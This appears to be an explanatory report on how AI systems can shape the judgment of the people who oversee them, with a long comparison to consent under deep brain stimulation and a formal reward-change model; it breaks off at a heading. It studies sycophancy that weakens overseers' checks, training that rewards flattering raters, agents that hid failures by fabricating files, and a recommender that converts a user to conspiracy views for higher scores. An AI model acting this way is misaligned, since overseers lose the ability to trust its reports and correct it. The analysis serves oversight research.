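# Overseers whose judgment is shaped by the AI system they oversee

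## How an AI system can change the judgment that is meant to check it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what an AI system does and correct, retrain or stop it when something is wrong. An overseer is anyone whose judgment serves that purpose, including a paid annotator who scores chatbot answers, a radiologist who reviews a scan after software has marked it, a programmer who approves a coding tool's next command, and an executive who decides whether to release a model. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

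An overseer's judgment is often influenced by the AI system, although oversight assumes that the two are at least roughly independent. People who work with an AI system read its explanations, get used to its style, come to trust or distrust it, and sometimes change their minds about what they want from it. Their approval may then be partly a product of the system they are approving. A similar problem arises in medicine when patients must consent to a brain stimulator while it alters their mood or judgment.

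### The oversight loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes or leaves things alone, and then keeps monitoring. Suppose a hospital uses software to look for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist sees that the software has missed a bleed, decides to override it and rewrites the report. Other overseers work on a slower cycle. A safety officer watches for error patterns across many patients, and a clinical lead may suspend the software or report the problem to its vendor.

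Oversight can be simplified to a loop of three steps: the AI system produces an output, an overseer judges it, and the verdict is used to train, release, correct or stop the system. The overseer's judgment depends on their beliefs, skills and preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses the term "cognitive state" for everything in a person that affects the evaluation, including emotions. The problem arises when the system's output changes the state that the overseer's judgment depends on.

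An overseer's verdict affects some AI systems more directly than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, developers train a model to produce outputs that human raters score highly. The raters are the overseers, though developers often train a second model to imitate them and use it for most of the scoring. A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user and usually treats clicks or other engagement as its score, so its users act as overseers without having been asked. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) distinguishes recommender systems, which learn the preferences people reveal by acting, from RLHF, which learns the preferences they state.

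An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little or no human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, includes only systems that can do most of their work independently, though they may still turn to a person for critical decisions. Because nobody can approve every step of such work, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at set points, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. In practice, the person making those decisions is often the user, who wants the job done and is also supposed to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users confirm one prompt after another and stop paying close attention to what they confirm.

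### Evidence, beliefs and standards

An AI system can change an overseer's judgment by changing the evidence the overseer sees, the overseer's beliefs and skill, or the overseer's standards, meaning what he or she wants from an output.

Evidence is the easiest to alter, because much of what an overseer knows about a system's work comes from the system. No falsehood is necessary. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows this for an ideally rational reasoner, one who updates by Bayes' rule. After seeing examples d₁ to dₙ, such a reasoner's belief in a hypothesis h is proportional to the starting belief multiplied by the probability of each example if h were true:

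p(h | d₀, …, dₙ) ∝ p(h | d₀) × p(d₁ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h)

Here d₀ is whatever the reasoner knew at the outset. The rule works if the examples come from the world. If a chatbot instead picks examples that suit the hypothesis the user already favours, each one pushes the user's belief further toward that hypothesis. The paper adapts psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which players learn that the numbers 2-4-6 obey a hidden rule and have to find it. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and gets 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 from a helpful chatbot has seen only true examples, and grows surer of the guess even if the real rule is "any three rising numbers". This can happen to an unbiased user who takes the examples for a fair sample, and a reader of an agent's progress report can easily make that assumption about the tests it mentions.

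Beliefs and skill determine what an overseer does with the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. It also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels proposed by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and when they thought well of AI. However, the experiment's own paper, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), reports that the accuracy of the first three screens made no difference to how people treated the next seven. People's attitudes to AI clearly mattered, but they had formed them beforehand, and a few minutes with the system did not change them. The way a system presents its answers may influence users more than its track record does. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*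 (2025) found that the amount of detail in an answer and the confidence of its wording can change both the position a user takes and how strongly the user holds it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that an overseer who believes the system knows more than he does is more likely to defer when he should not. This belief is hard to train away because it will often be correct.

An overseer's standards can drift even when all three of the conditions that Gaube and colleagues list for good monitoring are met: the relevant cues are available, the overseer notices them, and the overseer interprets them correctly. The overseer still sees and understands a flaw but no longer minds it. For example, a rater who has read long, confident, neatly formatted answers for months may come to want answers like that. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants or rates highly that is caused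 by a system's outputs. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* argues that some shift of this kind is inherent in any system that learns preferences, because the system adapts its behaviour to the person, the person responds, and the responses shape later preferences. The argument describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of the shift. Measuring it is also difficult, because standards and beliefs tend to change together. In one study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions toward the ones it suggested, and opinions usually involve both standards and beliefs.

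### By-product, selection and aim

Influence on an overseer can arise as a by-product of use, because training selected for it, or because the system aims at it.

An AI system can also change its overseers' judgment as a by-product, without any incentive to do so. Tumour-detection software can erode clinicians' unaided skill because they practise less, even if its design took no account of that skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same now holds for people who supervise AI agents.

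Training can select for behaviour that influences the overseer as long as the overseer's approval feeds back into it. An objective contains an influence incentive if the system can score higher by changing the overseer than by leaving them as they would otherwise have been. Training tries variations in behaviour and keeps those that score well, whatever the reason the rater was pleased. Carroll and colleagues warn that RLHF, without special measures, may teach a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The familiar case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy can also undermine an overseer's attempts to check the system. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained with RLHF tend to treat a request to reconsider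 as evidence that the first answer was wrong. An overseer who mistakenly challenges a sound answer may then see the system give in and conclude that the challenge was justified.

An AI system's influence on its overseers can start as a side effect, and training can then reinforce it. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen. Tired overseers approve quickly, and developers count the approvals as success. Training then moves toward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which overseers scrutinize even less. The human rater becomes, in their phrase, "the exploitable part of the reward channel". They present this as a possible loop and do not measure it, though each step is plausible on its own.

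Here, a system aims at influence if it picks an output because of the effect it predicts on the overseer, and would pick another if the prediction changed. To do this, it needs some model of the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues point to experiments in which agents that could not complete a task hid the fact, for example by substituting other sources for unavailable ones or fabricating files. An agent able to predict what its overseer will not inspect could go further and time or word its reports accordingly. The experiments show that the agents concealed their failures, but it is much harder to tell from behaviour alone whether they did so with a particular overseer in mind or had merely learned that finished-looking work scores well.

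### A worked example

Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, of which 30 are faulty, and its overseer never rejects a sound one. At first the overseer catches 80% of the faulty outputs, rejecting 24 and approving 76 outputs, made up of 70 sound ones and 6 faulty ones. Then the overseer's judgment changes, perhaps because the system's explanations have become more fluent, or because the overseer is tired or has come to trust the system. The overseer now catches only half the faulty outputs, rejecting 15 and approving 85 outputs, of which 15 are faulty.

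| | Before influence | After influence |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs among 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of faults caught | 80% | 50% |
| Outputs approved | 76 | 85 |
| Faulty outputs approved | 6 | 15 |
| False approval rate | 20% | 50% |

Approval has risen by nine points, but quality has not changed. The false approval rate, the share of faulty outputs that the overseer approves, has more than doubled. A developer who sees only approvals, and assumes that the overseer still catches 80% of faults, will wrongly conclude that the number of faulty outputs has fallen from 30 to about 19.

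Approvals cannot correct this mistake. If f is the share of outputs that are faulty and c is the share of faults caught, the approval rate is 1 − f × c. The rate rises when there are fewer faults and also when the overseer catches a smaller share of them, so it cannot distinguish the two, and training on approval rewards both. Training also rewards real improvement less as the overseer gets worse. Repairing one faulty output adds 0.8 expected approvals under the alert overseer but only 0.5 under the influenced one. If developers use approval rates to decide which agents should get more autonomy, the influenced overseer will end up with fewer outputs to check.

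Real overseers also reject sound work. In *Bias in the Loop*, people with a less favorable view of AI changed more labels that were already correct, but they were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. Because overseers can both reject correct work and approve errors, an approval rate is even harder to interpret.

### Why the overseer's own endorsement does not settle it

Asking an overseer whether she is content with how her judgment has changed may not show whether the AI system's influence was acceptable, because she answers using the changed judgment. Suppose she reviews her 85 approvals again. If she tends to miss a particular kind of fault, such as errors in confidently worded passages, she will miss those faults again and report in good faith that her standards have not slipped.

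Carroll and colleagues give a case about preferences. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health turns out to produce more of it than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. She endorses what happened, while the Alice who made the request might have been horrified. (Which of the two should have authority is a question with a formal literature of its own.)

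Philosophers have worked on the general problem for decades under the heading of autonomy. An influential view, associated with Harry Frankfurt, holds that a desire is one's own if one endorses it on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out the standard objection, that a manipulated person's reflective judgments may be just as tainted as the desires they endorse. Testing those judgments by further reflection raises the same problem again, without end. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) illustrates the problem with a woman whose upbringing taught her that women should be subordinate to men, and who judges on reflection that she leads a good life. Some philosophers reply that one has to consider how an attitude came about as well as whether the person endorses it. That seems the right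 approach for overseers, because other people can investigate what the system showed them and what its training rewarded.

People tend to endorse changes in their judgment after both good teaching and successful manipulation, so their endorsement is weak evidence of which one happened. It is not a bad sign in itself, since a student who has learned statistics will also approve of how the course changed her judgment. But Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably.

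The student also shows why influence itself cannot be the fault. An overseer whom no output could inform would be useless. Carroll and colleagues note that changing people is the main point of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot, and everyone's values owe a good deal to upbringing and culture. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, treats it as an error in its own right for AI systems to block legitimate changes of value. To separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) suggests consulting people's preferences about how their preferences form; most would accept learning and deliberate self-improvement, and reject subliminal techniques and induced addiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports no agreed test for manipulation. Defining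 it as hidden influence, for instance, leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people notice, and would often miss a chatbot's flattery for the same reason.

Oversight has a purpose, so where people agree on what counts as a fault, they can judge an influence by whether it made the overseer better or worse at finding faults. Suppose the system's explanations had taught the overseer to catch 90% of the 30 faulty outputs. She would approve 73 outputs, 3 of them faulty. This influence is clearly good, but training on approval would select against it because it lowers the number of approved outputs from 76 to 73. The comparison depends on the number of faulty outputs staying at 30. If the system has changed what the overseer regards as a fault, someone must first decide whether to count faults by her old standards or her new ones.

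## What brain stimulation shows about consent given under a device's influence

Some people with Parkinson's disease make different decisions depending on whether an implant in their brain is on or off, and doctors still need their consent to treatment. The implant is used for deep brain stimulation (DBS). Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them, by wires under the skin, to a battery-powered generator in the chest that sends out electrical pulses. DBS can relieve tremor and stiffness when drugs no longer do enough, and clinicians can adjust the current or switch it off. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) reports that most Parkinson's patients treated with DBS get relief and a better quality of life. In some of them, the current also affects mood, self-control or thinking. These are side effects in Parkinson's disease,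 but in experimental DBS for depression, changing mood is the purpose.

### A choice made with the stimulator off

Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported the best-known case, from the Netherlands, in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). A man with advanced Parkinson's disease had electrodes implanted in his subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure that helps control movement. Three years after the operation, aged 62, he went into hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation. He was behaving chaotically, had grandiose ideas and serious debts, and was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help.

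Changing the stimulator's settings returned the patient's mood, insight and judgment to normal, but his motor symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between gave him both a sound mind and usable movement. According to a later account by Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, the range of settings that gave him both had gradually disappeared as his disease progressed.

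The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward with stimulation, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks. After a thorough ethical evaluation, his doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose stimulation and the ward, and the regional psychiatric hospital admitted him under a legal commitment, as he wished.

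Asking him with the stimulator off solved the immediate problem. He was competent only when it was off, so the doctors had only one valid decision to follow, and he made it knowing from experience what both lives were like. It was less clear what should happen afterwards. The philosopher Walter Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds* (2009), notes the paradox that the man used his autonomy to choose a treatment that would take it away, including his ability to change his mind. This resembles an advance directive, in which a competent person leaves instructions for a time when he can no longer decide. But unlike a person with dementia, who loses capacity slowly and for good, this man lost his at once, and his doctors could restore it by switching off the stimulator.

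Glannon concludes that the doctors had a duty to offer to stop the stimulation at a later date and ask him again, and to respect his refusal if he competently refused that offer in advance. This seems right, but each time they stopped it, the patient would return to the condition he had accepted mania to escape, and Glannon does not say how often that would be justified.

The man's choice while unstimulated may also have been unsound, because distress at losing control of his body might have impaired his reasoning. Glannon replies that the man showed no obvious emotional impairment when he chose, and that even mild depression would not by itself have made him incompetent. That is a good answer about competence, but distress can also change what a competent person wants. Someone who cannot get out of bed may care more about movement than he otherwise would. Switching off the stimulator removed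 the mania but brought back the untreated disease, which has its own effects on judgment. The doctors could not have worked out the right answer without asking him, because people weigh physical relief against a clear mind very differently. Glannon contrasts him with Sigmund Freud, who endured a painful mouth cancer for years on nothing stronger than aspirin because he wanted to keep his mind clear.

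### Whether the choice was authentic

*Authenticity or autonomy?* (Kraemer, 2013) interprets the case as a conflict between autonomy and authenticity, where authenticity means roughly that a person's feelings and choices are really his own. Kraemer uses "autonomous" to mean mentally competent, as *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) points out. In that sense the man was autonomous only with the stimulator off. But Kraemer suggests that he may have felt like himself only with it on, and have found his unstimulated life alienating. If so, he gave up autonomy to be authentic. *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (Kraemer, 2011) had already argued for interpreting DBS cases in these terms, for both medical and philosophical purposes.

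Kraemer suggests, only as a possibility, that the patient felt authentic when stimulated. Richter objects that this is speculation, since only the patient's own testimony could show it. A simpler explanation is that he could not bear being bedridden and thought mania was the lesser evil.

The conflict between authenticity and autonomy also depends on how one defines autonomy. If an autonomous choice must express a person's own values as well as meet a standard of competence, then authenticity is part of autonomy and the two cannot conflict. Kraemer's case would then show only that a patient can pass a test of competence without the choice being fully his own, which is still useful to know.

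Other philosophers have tried to say what would make a patient's choice under stimulation his own. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) defend an account based on a person's values over time, in response to Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill, who focus on a single point in time. On an account like this, a manic patient's feeling of being himself at last would count for little if it clashed with everything he had valued for decades. Anyone applying such an account has to know what he valued, and relatives are the obvious people to ask. In their reply, *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value* (2017), Nyholm and O'Neill warn that patients may feel alienated if others try to impose values on them.

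In *Becoming more oneself?*, de Haan and colleagues found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder were particularly concerned with whether DBS had made them more or less themselves. Some thought it had made them more so, while others described changes that felt alien. The researchers add that liking a change doesn't show that it made someone more themselves, because getting closer to the person one would like to be is different from becoming more oneself. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* takes these mixed reports as a sign that there is no general answer to whether DBS helps or harms authenticity. The concept of authenticity is therefore little help to a doctor who has to decide which state a patient should be in when asked for consent.

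### Able to decide, but deciding differently

The Dutch patient could make a competent decision in only one state. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) also consider patients who can decide in both states but choose differently. They distinguish threshold effects, which move a person above or below the level of ability needed to decide, from supra-threshold effects, which leave the person able to decide but change what they choose.

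Their example of a threshold is the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales. A patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. A patient who cannot do so lacks capacity if the cause is an impairment of the mind or brain. These abilities come in degrees, but the law requires a yes or no answer for each decision, so the same person may have capacity for a simple choice and lack it for a complicated one.

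Brain stimulation can move a patient above or below the threshold for capacity to consent. Meier and D'Sa imagine Margaret, whose epilepsy responds well to deep brain stimulation. When her stimulator is off, she has seizures that make it hard to retain and weigh information, so her doctors should make sure it is on before they ask her anything important.

Ruth, who is also fictional, illustrates the supra-threshold effect. She has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and was recently diagnosed with bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or a harder one that attempts to remove it and might prolong her life. With the stimulator on, Ruth moves better but her mood is low. She fully understands both operations, and finds the risks and long recovery of the harder one unacceptable. With it off, her mood lifts and she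 feels more confident about the harder operation. She passes the legal test whether the stimulator is on or off.

| | Stimulator on | Stimulator off | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch patient | Manic, cannot decide | Bedridden, can decide | Threshold |
| Margaret (fictional) | Seizures controlled, can decide | Seizures, may be unable to decide | Threshold |
| Ruth (fictional) | Can decide, rejects the harder operation | Can decide, leans towards the harder operation | Supra-threshold |

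A capacity assessment would not reveal Ruth's problem, because her capacity is intact. Ruth is hypothetical, but Meier and D'Sa cite research that observed changes in risk aversion in Parkinson's patients receiving deep brain stimulation (DBS).

### The on/off check

Meier and D'Sa propose asking the patient to make the same decision twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. If a patient seems to lack capacity, the clinician should switch the device to its other state at least once and test again. If the patient has capacity, the clinician should offer to switch it and then repeat the question. Between the two attempts, the clinician waits for the effect of the current to build up or to fade, which is known as washout and can take up to a few hours. If the answers agree, Meier and D'Sa see no need to investigate further. Patients with capacity may refuse the check and still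 decide about their treatment.

If a patient gives the same answer with the device on and off, this can rule out only those effects of the device that disappear during washout. She may also remember her first answer and repeat it to be consistent. Her expectations about the device are another source of bias, which could be removed by hiding its state from her. This is sometimes possible. *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain* (Thomson, Segrave and colleagues, 2021) describes an Australian trial of DBS for depression in which patients spent five months on a random sequence of five settings, one of them inactive, without knowing which was which. A patient with Parkinson's disease, however, could usually tell that the device was off because her tremor would return.

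Meier and D'Sa also warn that the check suits psychiatric patients less well, because switching off a stimulator that treats a mental disorder may cause extreme distress or put someone in danger. They argue for the check but report no trial of it, which is common in this field. The scoping review *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covered 77 works. Of these, 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, and only two were original articles with quantitative data.

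### Five ways to resolve a discrepancy

If Ruth gives two different answers, her doctors need some way to proceed. Meier and D'Sa suggest five.

They could follow the answer she gives in her usual device state. If her stimulator is normally on, she would have the simple operation, and she would probably go on accepting the result because she would live with it under the same stimulation. But this assumes that her usual state will stay the same. If her doctors later had to reduce the current, she might wish she had tried to have the cancer removed.

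They could follow her latest answer, as hospitals normally do, since by then she has usually had the most time to think and take in new evidence. In Ruth's story the second consultation takes place with the device off, so she might well have the harder operation. But the device may have been off for only a few hours, and the result would have been the opposite if the consultations had happened in the other order.

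Following the patient's earliest answer would often give the same result as following the answer given in the patient's usual state, because patients tend to attend their first consultation with the device on its usual setting. But it gives Ruth the least time to reflect, and it makes her treatment depend on how her stimulator happened to be set when the cancer was found. The law would also have to change, because an earlier competent decision does not bind a patient who still has capacity.

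A more ambitious approach is to confront Ruth with her own reasons. The clinician records word for word why she prefers one operation, waits for the stimulation's effects to wear off, and asks for a fresh decision and fresh reasons. Ruth then reads her earlier reasons and considers whether they change her mind. Meier and D'Sa expect this to give the most detailed picture but to take a lot of clinicians' time. A deeper difficulty is that patients often cannot tell which part of their reasoning comes from the stimulation, because its influence blends into a story that makes sense to them. Ruth might say she is being realistic about surgery while the stimulator is on, then attribute that view to her low mood when it is off. To be fair to both sets of reasons, the clinician would have to switch the device back on and let her assess the second set in her original state, and she may still disagree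 with herself afterward.

At that point, Meier and D'Sa write, Ruth has "no neutral first-personal viewpoint" from which to judge between the two choices, because she is always either stimulated or not. They consider whether a clinician could judge for her by asking which choice fits her life story better, but few clinicians know a patient well enough. A relative might, but would bring their own views, and Ruth would have to agree to involve them.

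Finally, the doctors could redesign the options until she chooses the same one in both states, for example by offering the harder operation with much more help during recovery. This would avoid the dispute, but such an option does not always exist. The doctors could also produce agreement too easily, by narrowing the options until she has no choice left.

Meier and D'Sa do not rank the five, because that would require a theory of what makes a preference authentic. They also don't assume that the unstimulated answer is the true one. A stimulator can become part of who someone is, and a patient's authentic preferences may be the ones she expresses with it on. The on/off check can therefore show that the device affects a decision, but not which decision is right.

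### Why reversibility matters, and where it runs out

All of this assumes that doctors can undo the influence. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, argues that this ability helps considerably to make consent valid. He is answering critics who say DBS is less reversible than its supporters claim and should face the same legal restrictions in psychiatry as operations that destroy brain tissue.

Pugh separates two meanings of "reversible". In the weaker sense, a change is temporary, like a cold, but no one can choose when it ends. In the stronger sense, which he calls "full-blooded" reversibility, someone can also control when the change begins and ends. Many effects of deep brain stimulation (DBS) are reversible in the stronger sense because they depend on the current.

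Being able to stop deep brain stimulation (DBS) helps consent. Unlike a patient whose surgeon has destroyed tissue, a patient with a stimulator can repeatedly decide whether to continue, and she can act on what she learns during treatment. For example, she may have accepted a small risk of a side effect but would have refused the treatment had she known the side effect would occur. If it does occur, she can still stop the stimulation.

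One of Pugh's arguments concerns what the philosopher Laurie Paul calls a transformative experience, one that is radically new to a person and fundamentally changes her. A person can't know beforehand what such an experience will be like, and it may alter the values she would use to judge it. That makes informed consent hard to obtain. A reversible treatment can avoid this problem because the patient can try it, return to her earlier state, and then decide. The Dutch patient, for example, had experienced both mania and severe disability before he chose between them.

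The argument works better for the moment of choice than for the period afterwards. Pugh emphasises that the patient can control whether the changed state continues. But once the Dutch patient was manic again, he could not competently reconsider, and reversing the change depended on his doctors' willingness to stop the current and ask him.

Some physical effects of DBS may also be irreversible. Inserting electrodes can scar brain tissue. In some patients treated for movement disorders for more than four and a half years, the benefits persisted after the current stopped, possibly because their brains had reorganised. This had not happened in an earlier study of patients treated for six months. Pugh doesn't find lasting benefits especially troubling, and patients have years to stop before they appear, but he accepts that long-term data are lacking. Meier and D'Sa add that prolonged stimulation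 might eventually make mental effects permanent too. A patient could then switch off the device without getting her earlier judgment back, and comparing her answers with the device on and off would show no discrepancy because both came from a changed brain. They want doctors to warn patients of this possibility.

### The clinical safeguards

Doctors and ethicists have used or proposed several safeguards for patients whose treatment may affect their judgment.

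- Capacity assessment: a clinician tests whether the patient can understand the information, see how it applies to her, reason about it and express a choice. Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2018), in *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*, report that symptoms such as mania are linked to incapacity, but that data on the decision-making of DBS patients are scarce.
- On/off check: the clinician asks for the same decision in both device states. Comparing overseers who have and have not been exposed to an AI system applies the same idea.
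- Advance statement: while competent, the patient records what should happen if she loses capacity. Richter thinks this could help in an untreatable manic state, but considers it too intrusive to remove an implant on the strength of an old statement when only the patient's personality has changed.
- Independent assessor or tribunal: someone outside the treatment team reviews the decision. All the patients whom Thomson and colleagues interviewed had needed approval from the Victorian Mental Health Tribunal before they could have DBS for depression.
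- Limits on patient control of settings: clinicians fix a safe range, and patients can adjust the current only within it, as Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues describe.
- Right to withdraw: the patient can end the treatment. In practice she needs a doctor's help more than someone on medication does, because anyone can stop taking a pill, as Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out.

Consent also has to be repeated, because patients cannot foresee everything they are agreeing to. Before surgery, the patients and caregivers in the Australian study knew more about the risks of the operation than about the risks of the stimulation. One patient later described an adjustment that left them frightened and unable to stop talking.

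### What the safeguards rely on

These safeguards work as well as they do partly because doctors have a record of who has a stimulator and how it is set, so they know which influence to test for. Doctors can also switch the device off, and most of its mental effects then fade within hours. Meier and D'Sa consider on/off checks impracticable for electroconvulsive therapy, whose effects last longer, and for drugs that take weeks to leave the body.

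Moreover, the current reaches only the patient's brain, so the doctor who assesses her and any tribunal that reviews the case can judge without being under its influence. This matters most when the patient cannot see that anything is wrong. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, researchers discussed unwanted changes such as mania, which are particularly hard to manage in patients who do not recognise that their mental state is harming them.

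The last condition, that nobody trains the device on the patient's approval, is easy to overlook because it nearly always holds in ordinary DBS for Parkinson's disease. The stimulator delivers the current that a clinician has set. It may make Ruth more pessimistic about surgery, but it does not try out different currents and keep the ones that lead her to consent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does something close to this with an AI system's outputs.

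Psychiatric DBS comes closer to violating this condition. When a clinician adjusts the settings for depression, they judge success partly by how the patient says she feels while under the influence of the current. Her approval therefore helps select the stimulation that shapes her approval. But the process is slow, and the clinician can notice if a delighted patient has become manic.

Newer devices can adjust stimulation without a clinician making each change. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a closed-loop stimulator, an algorithm reads the patient's brain activity and continuously adjusts the timing and strength of stimulation. This makes an on/off check harder to interpret, because "on" no longer refers to one stable setting. Richter discusses an imagined patient who has such a device for depression and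 goes to a funeral. The device can detect her brain activity but not where she is, so it might treat her grief as a symptom. If it lifted her mood, she might not know that her calm came from the stimulator.

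## Which version of the overseer should count

Ruth's doctors had no neutral way to choose between her two answers. Anyone who trains an AI system on human judgments has a similar problem and has to settle it earlier. If the system can change its overseers, the training objective, which is the rule for scoring behaviour, has to specify which version of an overseer provides the scores, because the two versions may disagree. Developers often make this choice without stating it, by deciding when to collect feedback. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model that makes the choice explicit.

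### A decision process in which the scorer can change

The model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard way to describe a problem in reinforcement learning. An MDP has four parts:

- S, the states the world can be in;
- A, the actions open to the system;
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the system takes action a in state s;
- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that move, which is a number.

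A policy π is a rule for picking actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. The total reward is Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

In a standard Markov decision process (MDP), the reward function R stays fixed. That suits a video game, where a point is worth as much in the last minute as in the first, but it suits human judges less well. The Dynamic Reward MDP therefore adds Θ, the set of the person's possible cognitive states, and gives each state θ its own reward function Rθ. The transition rule becomes T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), so an action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the state of the world. The same step can get a different score in each cognitive state.

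Rθ is whatever the best available method of learning rewards would produce if a developer applied it to the person in state θ, including any tiredness, bias or false belief, so it need not express anyone's true values. This is an advantage in a model of overseers, because developers train on the scores that raters actually give.

One could instead treat θ as part of the world's state and keep a single reward function. This is mathematically valid, but someone still has to decide which θ to use when scoring each step. Using the θ current at that step is one contested choice.

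To say that a system influenced someone, one also has to say compared with what. The comparison here is with an inaction policy, π₀, under which the system does nothing at any step. People change anyway, and their "natural reward evolution" is the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states under π₀. A policy π influences the person if it alters those probabilities:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

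An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This definition is broader than some earlier ones because it includes side effects. If an objective rewarded only random behaviour, and random behaviour happened to change people, the objective would still create an influence incentive. The broader definition seems right for oversight, because the loss of a radiologist's skill does the same harm whether or not it helped the software meet its objective.

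Inaction is easier to define formally than to identify in a real system. For example, a recommender has to show something, and it isn't obvious which selection counts as doing nothing.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. His scores depend on which state he is in.

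| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Bob is still natural when he first sees the content, so he scores the first step −100. The content converts him, and he scores every later step of the same kind +100. Doing nothing scores 10 per step, so it is better over one step (10 against −100) and over two (20 against 0). Over three steps, influencing Bob scores higher (100 against 30), and each further step adds 90 to its lead. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Natural Bob would have scored those three steps at −300, since he objects to the content even in a future where he would enjoy it.

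A developer might try to prevent this by asking Bob at the start what he wants and scoring every step by his answers. This works if Bob is in his natural state when the developer asks, because over three steps inaction scores 30 and influence scores −300. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, influence scores 300 and inaction −300, so the best policy is to keep feeding him the content. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, that policy would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. The two cases differ only in when the developer asked, but asking again later may not help either, because if Bob has been kept in the influenced state, he will ask to stay there.

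Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every version of the person that the system could produce.

A defender of moment-by-moment scoring could accept the result and say that perhaps the system should convert Bob, since he gets more of what he wants if the numbers are right. But this assumes that scores from different versions of a person share a common scale and can be added. If uninfluenced Bob understood how the scores were summed, he could change his objection from −100 to −10,000, and influenced Bob could raise his own score in response, without end.

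An example in the paper's appendix is more damaging. Before the AI system influences her, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards, she scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction at every step, but the sum of the scores favours influencing her until the last step, because the changed version scores everything higher. Over three steps, never influencing her totals 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence can therefore raise the total even if a rater never comes to prefer it, as long as exposure to it makes her score more generously.

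### Eight ways to choose the scorer

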